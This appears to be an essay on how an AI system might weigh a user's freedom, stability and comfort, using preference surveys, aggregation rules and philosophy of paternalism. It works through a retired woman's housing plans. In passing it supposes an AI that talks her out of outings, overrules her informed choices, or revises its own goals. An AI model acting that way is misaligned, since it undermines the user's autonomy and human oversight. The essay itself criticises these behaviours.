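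Political groups differed less over personal choices than over policy. For personal choices, liberals ranked freedom of choice 7th, moderates 6th and conservatives 11th, according to the study's web appendix (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2013). Financial security ranked 14th, 10th and 6th for the same three groups, and how happy one feels ranked 20th, 44th and 50th. The weights are again closer than the ranks. Feeling happy, for example, has a weight of 0.30 for liberals and 0.23 for conservatives. On policy, liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first out of 131 aspects, and conservatives ranked it 113th.

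Social status and power over other people came last in the personal choices, with weights slightly below zero. This is hard to believe, since much other research suggests that people want status. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* found that status helped explain people's choices. Benjamin and colleagues therefore suspect that some respondents stated the preferences they wish they had.

The researchers don't think this is necessarily a fault, because the preferences a person would like to have may be a better guide to her welfare than the ones she acts on. Many philosophers prefer informed desires to actual ones for a similar reason. But the survey could make comfort look less important than it is, because, as the researchers point out, people answering a survey may be in a deliberative frame of mind and give emotions less weight than they would in real life. Freedom from pain ranked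 49th, for example, but someone with a toothache would probably rank it higher.

### The follow-up survey

The first survey didn't ask how much of each aspect people already had, and people may have used answers such as "much higher" and "somewhat higher" differently. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both problems in *What Do People Want?*. People first rated their own level of an aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between changes of 1 to 8 points from that level. Suppose the woman would choose 4 more points of comfort over 1 more point of freedom, but 2 more points of freedom over 4 more points of comfort. A point of freedom is then worth between 2 and 4 points of comfort to her.

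The revised version of the paper draws on over half a million choices by 896 people, covering 126 aspects. According to its abstract, people value family, money and health most. The highest marginal utilities were for family well-being and health and for "financial freedom and security". Happiness, life satisfaction and meaning were important, but less so. Financial freedom is only one kind of freedom, and money also buys comfort and stability, so this result doesn't favour any of the woman's three plans.

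The first version of *What Do People Want?* (May 2025) had a different headline sample, of 3,358 people and over a million choices, although its main estimates also came from 896 people. A point of happiness or life satisfaction was worth about 1.6 to 2 points of the average aspect, while aspects related to family, financial stability and health were typically worth 5 to 20. The health of one's children was worth 67. The researchers also listed the absence of worry among the most highly valued aspects, although it had come only 52nd in the earlier survey. So people may care a good deal about not worrying, which is part of comfort and also something security gives them. In preliminary slides for the same study, a group of aspects labelled "peace and security" came fifth of 14, behind family, financial security, love and physical health.

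These comparisons depend on what counts as a point. In the first version's example, whether people value watermelons more than grapes depends on whether we compare them by the piece or by the pound. When the researchers replaced points with standard deviations of people's ratings, the ranking hardly changed. Differences in how people use the scale matter less here than when comparing two people. If the woman squeezes all her ratings into half the scale, each of her points is worth twice as much, but the ratio between freedom and comfort stays the same. The ratio changes only if she squeezes one more than the other.

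The two surveys also differ in how they account for effects on other people. The follow-up (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) instructs respondents to judge public goods, such as trust in the courts, only by what they would mean for themselves and their loved ones. Respondents imagine moving to one of two copies of Earth, both of which will continue to exist whichever they choose. The low values for public goods in the follow-up therefore don't contradict the high weight on freedom from corruption in the earlier policy votes.

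### How far individuals differ

According to the revised version, people's preferences differ substantially within demographic groups but not between them. A system would therefore learn little about the woman's weights from knowing that she is 78, retired and living alone. In the first version, a person one standard deviation above the typical value weighted the standard measures of happiness and life satisfaction about 1.8 to 2.6 times as heavily as the typical person did. If that factor is 2 and the typical person values a point of happiness at 1.8 points of the average aspect, about two thirds of people will value it at between 0.9 and 3.6 points. People agreed more about happiness than about most other aspects.

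Part of the variation comes from what people already have. For many aspects, people who had less valued an improvement more, as we would expect if everyone wanted the same things but some found them harder to get. For others, the relationship was flat or reversed, which suggests that people had more because they cared more. A flat relationship is hard to interpret in the woman's case. If she has few outings and doesn't want more, she may never have liked going out, or a system may have talked her out of it.

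A simpler way to learn her weights would be to ask how important freedom and comfort are to her. In the follow-up, such importance ratings agreed well with the weights researchers inferred from people's choices (a correlation of 0.84). But the ratings rose with the *logarithm* of marginal utility, so each additional standard unit of rated importance corresponded to a marginal utility about 4.4 times as high. If the woman rated freedom 8 out of 10 and comfort 6, a system that used those ratings as weights would probably treat the two as much closer to equal than she does.

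The researchers also checked whether people were trying to make a good impression. Aspects that others might look down on someone for wanting got lower values, but this accounted for only 15 percent of the variation, and correcting for it changed the ranking little. The revised version gives a range of estimates, from taking the answers at face value to possibly correcting them too much.

### Outside the United States

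Both surveys used American respondents, and the first drew its aspects only from English-language sources. Evidence from other countries covers narrower questions. Ferreira et al., in *Freedom counts*, studied whether people value freedom of choice only because it leads to a better option, and describe their results as "strikingly robust across countries". The six-nation survey of consumer choice also found that people in most countries wanted more options than they had.

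Together these studies make it less likely that only Americans care about having options. They don't show that people in India or Russia would rank freedom of choice just below financial security, since neither study compares the two. Even if tastes were the same everywhere, the ranking could easily change with circumstances. For example, extra security should be worth more where fewer people can count on keeping their homes.

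### What such numbers can settle

Benjamin and colleagues designed their method for small changes from people's present lives, and the weights it produces can be wrong for large ones. In the example of the woman with 12 units of resources, a system using her starting weights would predict a gain of 0.51 from moving all 6 units of her freedom into stability and comfort, but her utility would fall by 1.01.

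If a person prefers a balanced mixture of goods to the extremes, any change that scores as a loss under the current weights is a loss, however large the change. But a change that scores as a gain may be a gain or a loss. Survey weights are therefore more useful for ruling out a drastic plan than for recommending one. A system that relied on them would have to ask the woman again as her life changed, and the researchers recommend that governments repeat their surveys for the same reason.

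Adding up weighted answers can also count the same thing twice. Suppose a step up in financial security is worth 3 to the woman and a step down in worry is worth 2, but both together are worth only 4, because some of her worry is about money. Benjamin and colleagues propose testing for this overlap by offering people the two improvements separately and then together. The test would be especially useful for stability and comfort, since feeling secure is part of both.

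Even careful surveys cannot establish that people are right about what is good for them. A hedonist can accept every figure in these studies and still argue that people overrate money and options because they misjudge what will make them feel good. To test that claim, researchers would have to follow people after they got what they chose and measure how they felt. If those who chose security or freedom turned out no happier, the hedonist would say that they had made a mistake, while others would say that they had been choosing something other than happiness.

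## Rules for trading the components off, and who sets the weights

Surveys can help estimate how much people care about freedom, stability and comfort, but an AI system still needs a rule for turning those estimates into a choice. The table applies four common rules to the retired woman's plans: A (her own home, still driving), B (a serviced flat with a fixed routine) and C (her own home, with the system doing nearly everything). Two of the rules appear twice, in slightly different versions.

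| Rule | Plan it picks |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with each component on a fixed scale | C |
| Weighted sum with the same weights, scoring each component from the worst plan to the best | B |
| Freedom first, with the rest only breaking ties | A |
| Stability of at least 0.90, then the most freedom | C |
| Stability of at least 0.95, then the most freedom | B |
| The plan whose weakest component is strongest | C |

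Every plan wins at least once, although the facts about her life are the same throughout.

### Adding up, and the problem of units

A weighted sum multiplies each component by its weight and adds the results. Suppose the woman gives stability a weight of 0.70, and freedom and comfort 0.15 each. Because the units differ, the system must first put each component on a scale from 0 to 1. It could divide her bits of freedom by 4, leave the chance of lasting as it is, and divide comfort by 10. Or, for each component, it could score the worst plan 0 and the best plan 1, and place the other plan proportionally between them.

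| Plan | Activities | Chance of lasting | Comfort | Total on fixed scales | Total from worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 (4 bits) | 0.80 | 5 | 0.785 | 0.150 |
| B | 4 (2 bits) | 0.95 | 7 | 0.845 | 0.775 |
| C | 8 (3 bits) | 0.90 | 9 | 0.878 | 0.692 |

The totals differ because the chances of lasting run only from 0.80 to 0.95, and the second method stretches that range over the whole scale. Ten more percentage points of stability are worth 1.9 bits of freedom on the fixed scales and 6.2 bits on the stretched ones. A weight of 0.70 therefore means nothing until someone has chosen the scale. It would be better to ask the woman directly how many of her outings she would give up for a given improvement in the chance of keeping the rest.

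Another fault of stretching the scales is that adding a plan nobody wants can change the winner. Suppose the system adds plan D, moving in with her nephew, which offers 4 activities, a 0.50 chance of lasting and a comfort of 5. Plan D is worst or joint worst on everything and scores zero. But it extends the stability scale down to 0.50, which shrinks B's lead over C there, and C now beats B by 0.847 to 0.775. A company could steer its users by adding bad options to the list.

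The United Nations avoids this problem in its Human Development Index by fixing a minimum and maximum for each indicator in advance, which UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) call goalposts. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) explains that the index took an ordinary average of its three components until 2010 and has used a geometric mean since then. An advantage of multiplying the components is that halving one component's scores lowers every plan's total in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. Moving a component's zero point can still change the ranking.

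Any such formula also contains exchange rates that most users never see. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* points out that combining income with life expectancy puts a price on a year of life, whether or not anyone states it. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2010) reports that the index's new formula greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones, so a poor country's index could rise with slight economic growth even as its health system collapsed. Ravallion wanted the index's trade-offs stated openly, and the woman's system could do the same by telling her what she would give up under its formula.

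### Putting freedom first

Under strict priority, the system needs no exchange rates. It compares the plans on freedom alone and considers stability and comfort only to break ties, so it picks plan A. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) set out the mathematics in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. The reward becomes an ordered list of numbers, and even a tiny gain in the first outweighs any gain in the second. Such preferences violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, that preferences change smoothly with the probabilities, so no single number can represent them. The researchers mainly have safety in mind. In their example, a system gives up a large reward to take a safer route, but goes for the reward when both routes are equally risky.

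Exact ties are rare, so the lower priorities hardly ever count. If another plan offered the woman 17 activities, a 10 percent chance of lasting and a comfort of 1, the rule would rank it above plan A. Hardly anyone values having more options that much. Strict priority is easier to defend when it protects a short list of particular freedoms.

John Rawls, its best-known defender, gives such a list in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981): freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that come with the rule of law. He gives no priority to "liberty as such". A government may limit one of these liberties only for the sake of others on the list, and never to make people richer, even if the people who lose the liberty would gain the money. Rules that merely organise a liberty, such as taking turns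 to speak in a debate, don't count as limiting it.

Rawls gave these liberties priority only where a society's institutions, traditions and economy allow people to exercise them effectively. He also wanted to keep the list short, because each addition weakens the protection of the most essential liberties and brings back the case-by-case balancing he was trying to avoid.

This gives plan A little support, because driving isn't on the list and Rawls was writing about how a society should arrange its institutions, not how a retired woman should weigh the goods in her own life. If developers borrowed his idea, they might forbid the system to stop her from voting, choosing her own friends or practising her religion, however much comfort that would bring her. All three plans could meet that standard, so she would still need another way to choose between them.

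### Minimum levels

Setting a minimum level for a component gives it priority only until it reaches that level. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a version of this rule for self-driving cars. The system considers its objectives in order and counts each one only up to a threshold. If the minimum for stability is 0.90, plans B and C both meet it, and C offers more freedom. If the minimum is 0.95, only B meets it.

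Whoever sets the floor therefore has as much influence as someone setting a weight, and the effects can be more sudden. If the system's estimate for plan C dropped from 0.90 to 0.89, a change too small for anyone to notice, a floor of 0.90 would exclude the plan, and the woman would end up in the flat with half as many activities.

Setting several floors may rule out every plan. Suppose she wants at least 8 activities, a 0.95 chance of keeping them and a comfort of at least 7. No plan offers all three. Under the rule from the driving study, the choice then depends on which component ranks first. If stability ranks first, the system picks B. If freedom ranks first, A and C tie because activities beyond 8 don't count, and the system picks C because it is more stable.

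*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) gives the example of a content moderation system that has to decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a war photograph that shows a naked child. Removing it has one consideration in its favour and one against, while leaving it up has two in favour and one against. If an acceptable option needs two considerations in its favour, the system must leave the photograph up. If any consideration against an option vetoes it, both options are unacceptable, and the system needs a further rule.

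Floors make most sense where falling below a certain level ruins everything else. The woman needs a roof that keeps the rain out before she can enjoy much else in any plan. It is harder to see why a 95 percent chance of keeping her bridge afternoons should be a floor.

### Protecting the weakest component

The last rule picks the plan whose lowest score is highest. On the fixed scales, plan A's lowest score is 0.5 for comfort, plan B's is 0.5 for freedom, and plan C's is 0.75 for freedom, so the system picks C. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes this rule among its ways of combining objectives, along with a softer version that uses a smoothed minimum. The rule has no explicit weights, but the choice of scales affects the result as weights would. If the system scored freedom as a share of 16 activities instead of in bits, plan C's lowest score would fall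 to 0.5, and C would tie with plan A.

This rule is also called the Rawlsian social welfare function, which is a little misleading. Rawls wanted to protect the worst-off people, each of whom has her own life and could reasonably object to losing out so that others could gain. Comfort is only one part of a person's welfare, so if the woman doesn't much mind being uncomfortable, it isn't unjust for comfort to be her lowest score. The rule is more useful as a precaution for designers who know little about her weights, because it steers them away from plans that leave her with almost none of something.

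### When neither option is better

All these rules either rank the plans or result in a tie. Raz doubted that this is always possible. In his example, someone has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, yet a small improvement to one wouldn't make it the better choice. The same is true of the choice between political freedom and material security. Raz called such options incommensurable.

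The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several other explanations. One career may be better than another even though we can't tell which. John Broome thinks "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Ruth Chang thinks two things can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

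Chang argues for this by comparing Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative. Chang then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one with hardly any talent. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that one small difference in a single respect can't make comparable things incomparable. Applying this at each step back up the line, Chang concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. The argument resembles the claim that a man can never go bald by losing one hair at a time, and it may fail for the same reason, since many small differences can add up to a large one.

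In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that a machine may flip a coin when it is uncertain, when its options can't be compared, or when a concept is vague, but not just because two options are on a par, as having children and pursuing a career might be. She wants machines to recognise such hard choices and bring in a human. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* reports that she now has public funding to develop the idea.

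Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, is less strict, and seems right that whether it is acceptable to pick at random depends on how important the choice is as well as how the options compare. Someone who finds neither Lisbon nor Barcelona better for a holiday can pick one at random. A coin toss seems wrong for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother, though the options may be incommensurable in both cases.

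Wang also points out that today's systems don't identify hard choices, because a weighted sum always ranks one option above the other or gives them equal scores. Engineers sometimes list all the options that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another, but that doesn't help much, because the list would include all three of the woman's plans and even a plan that was slightly more comfortable than C and terrible in every other way.

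Wang suggests giving the system several reasonable sets of weights and treating a choice as hard when those sets favor different options. Suppose the woman thinks stability deserves a weight between 0.50 and 0.70, with the rest split equally between freedom and comfort. On the worst-to-best scales, plan C beats plan B by 0.708 to 0.625 when stability has a weight of 0.50, but B beats C by 0.775 to 0.692 when it has a weight of 0.70. Plan A comes last at both weights. If plan C became slightly more comfortable, it would still lose to B at 0.70, so the two plans aren't simply tied. The system could drop plan A and ask her about the other two.

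An AI system can't always ask people what to do. A self-driving car, for example, can't stop for a discussion whenever it faces a hard choice. Wang considers letting systems settle such choices by revising their own goals, as people sometimes do, but thinks current systems can't do this the way people can. Letting systems revise their own goals might also be dangerous, and people may want to keep some of these decisions for themselves.

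If the system does have to choose, it can reasonably use Sen's standard, which only requires picking an option that isn't worse than any other. But it should take earlier choices into account each time it applies the standard. Otherwise, it could move her from the house to the flat and then back to the same house, now with a leaking roof. People also benefit from sticking with a home or career. Once she has chosen, the system should treat her choice as settled until she reopens it or her circumstances change a lot.

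### Objectives that stay uncertain

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes. He starts from proofs in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. One of these proofs is by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius.

1. Some population of very happy people, all equally well off, is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
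2. Making those happy people slightly happier, and adding many people whose lives are only just worth living, doesn't make things worse.
3. If the added group is large enough, giving everyone the same welfare, slightly above that group's level, is at least as good.
4. Making everyone in that equal population slightly better off is an improvement.

After the fourth step, everyone still has a life barely worth living, yet the population is better than the happy one we started with. That contradicts the first step. Each condition seems reasonable, but no complete and consistent ranking can meet them all.

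Eckersley would let the objective be uncertain instead of rejecting one of the conditions. A system could leave some comparisons open. He proves that it must leave at least two open in a cycle like this one, because settling all but one would imply an answer to the last. Or the system could assign a probability to each comparison. In a cycle of n steps, at least one condition must then have a probability of at least 1/n of being violated, which is 25 percent for a cycle of four. The system could act when one option is clearly most likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person.

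The proposal has limits that Eckersley mostly acknowledges. A system that cannot decide between options can wait, ask, choose at random or look for a better option, and he thinks none of these is ideal. He expects similar conflicts between well-being, freedom and knowledge, but his proofs are about populations. They don't show that the woman's preferences among three plans must be inconsistent. A weighted sum ranks those plans without contradiction, but the weights are hard to justify.

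### Trade-offs between people

A system that serves a whole village, for example by planning its bus timetable, also has to combine different people's weights. It could average them. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* examines whether a proposal of this kind for self-driving cars is fair to minorities and whether people would misstate their views. Suppose three villagers give stability a weight of 0.9 and the woman gives it 0.1. The average is 0.7, far from what she wants, and she could lower it slightly, to 0.675, by claiming a weight of 0. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) instead adapts voting methods, such as approval voting, to choose among the ways a system could behave.

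Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers who pool people's views are still making a moral choice, only less visibly, because someone has to decide whose views count, how to measure them, and which procedure to use. That seems right, since the bus timetable will look different depending on whether the driver has a vote. But most of what happens in the woman's home affects her much more than anyone else, so there is little reason to give the village a say in it.

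### The case for leaving it to her

Mill's *On Liberty* contains the classic argument for letting a person weigh the components of her own welfare. Mill held that other people may advise her, reason with her and plead with her, but that her own good isn't a sufficient reason to force her. One of his grounds was that even ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can.

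A system that has watched her for years may weaken this argument, since it might predict better than she can how she would feel in the flat. Better predictions don't affect the argument from incommensurability. If several weightings are equally reasonable, no single one is right, so the system can't know the right one better than she does. That protects her choice between plans B and C in the example above, but not a choice outside the reasonable range, such as giving up all her friends for a slightly warmer bedroom.

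Many people would say that she should decide even then, out of respect. She is an adult with the same standing as the system's designers, and overruling her about her own house treats her as if she were in their care.

Leaving the weights to her gives priority to her being the one who chooses, but not to her having many options, since she can give options a weight of zero and move to the flat. Suppose she picks plan A, which has an expected comfort of 4.0, when plan C offers 8.1. If the system lets her keep plan A however large the gap, it ranks her choosing above her comfort. If it would overrule her once the gap reached 5 points, somebody else has decided how much her choosing is worth, so that rule isn't neutral either.

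However, this priority can be a claim about who has the right to decide rather than about welfare. A doctor may be sure that a patient is making her life worse by refusing an operation and still think that nobody has the right to operate. In the same way, a hedonist could believe that comfort is all that matters for the woman's welfare and still design a system that leaves the decision to her. If she is tired of deciding, she can also trade choice for comfort by telling the system to decide for her, as long as she can take the decisions back.

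### When someone else may step in

Mill allowed exceptions, such as stopping a man from walking onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger, and it is a risk rather than a certainty, he may cross. Philosophers call this kind of interference soft paternalism, which is limited to cases where the person isn't making an informed and voluntary choice. Hard paternalism also allows overriding choices that are informed and voluntary.

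Haste is the easiest case. If the woman quarrels with her daughter and tells the system at midnight to sell the house, the system can wait until morning with almost no harm to her. A person addicted to gambling often wants both to stop and to place the next bet, so someone who interferes may be acting on one of her own wishes. But the system would need her to say which wish to support. Otherwise, it could treat any habit it scored badly as an addiction.

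Mill also excluded children from his principle. A six-year-old shouldn't decide how to weigh the pleasure of eating sweets against the health of her teeth. But whoever decides for her should prepare her to take over, and should let her make small decisions well before she can make large ones.

Manipulated choices need a different response. If a system has spent a month talking the woman out of going out, her stated preference for staying in is poor evidence of what she values. That doesn't entitle the system to decide for her. It would be better for a friend to take her out a few times before someone other than the system asks her again.

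In all these cases, somebody has to judge whether she is choosing properly, and a system with its own objective is badly placed to do so. A system rewarded for comfort might judge her hasty whenever she chose plan A. The test should therefore cover how she chose, including whether she had time, knew the main facts, and was free from pressure. Being 78 isn't evidence that she fails it. The system should apply the same test when she picks the plan with the highest score.

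### Defaults, trials and promises to oneself

The system has to act before she has told it what she values, and many people never change a default, so the company's starting weights may end up shaping many lives. Average weights from surveys are a reasonable first guess, but no more than that, because people of the same age differ too much. For large decisions, it seems safer to start with the life she already has. This favours plan A, perhaps more than it deserves, but she had at least some part in choosing her current life.

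She can learn things from trying a plan that she could not learn from any questionnaire. Suppose there is an even chance that moving to the flat would make her life 4 points better or 6 points worse. Moving for good has an expected loss of 1 point, so she should stay where she is if that is the only alternative. But suppose she could rent the flat for a month, which would make her life half a point worse, and would know by the end whether it suited her. She would then stay only if it did, so the expected gain would be 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, and she should try it.

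Some trials are harder to undo than they look. After six months of plan C, she may have lost her confidence in driving, even though the car is still in the garage. The system could deal with this by making sure she drives every week during the trial. Waiting is also risky, because someone else may take the flat while she decides.

People sometimes want to make a choice harder to reverse. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The woman might ask the system in September to reject any excuse she makes for missing choir in January. The system couldn't do this if it always followed her latest instruction, but if it always followed the earlier one, she could never change her mind.

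She could solve most of this problem by agreeing that she can cancel the arrangement whenever she likes, but only with two days' notice. Then she couldn't get out of choir just because the evening was cold, but she could still leave if she really changed her mind. The arrangement should also have an end date, so that she has to renew it deliberately.

Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. The same reasoning applies to a user who asks the system to set her weights permanently and ignore any later objection. The system could agree to set them for as long as she liked, but it should refuse to make the arrangement irrevocable.
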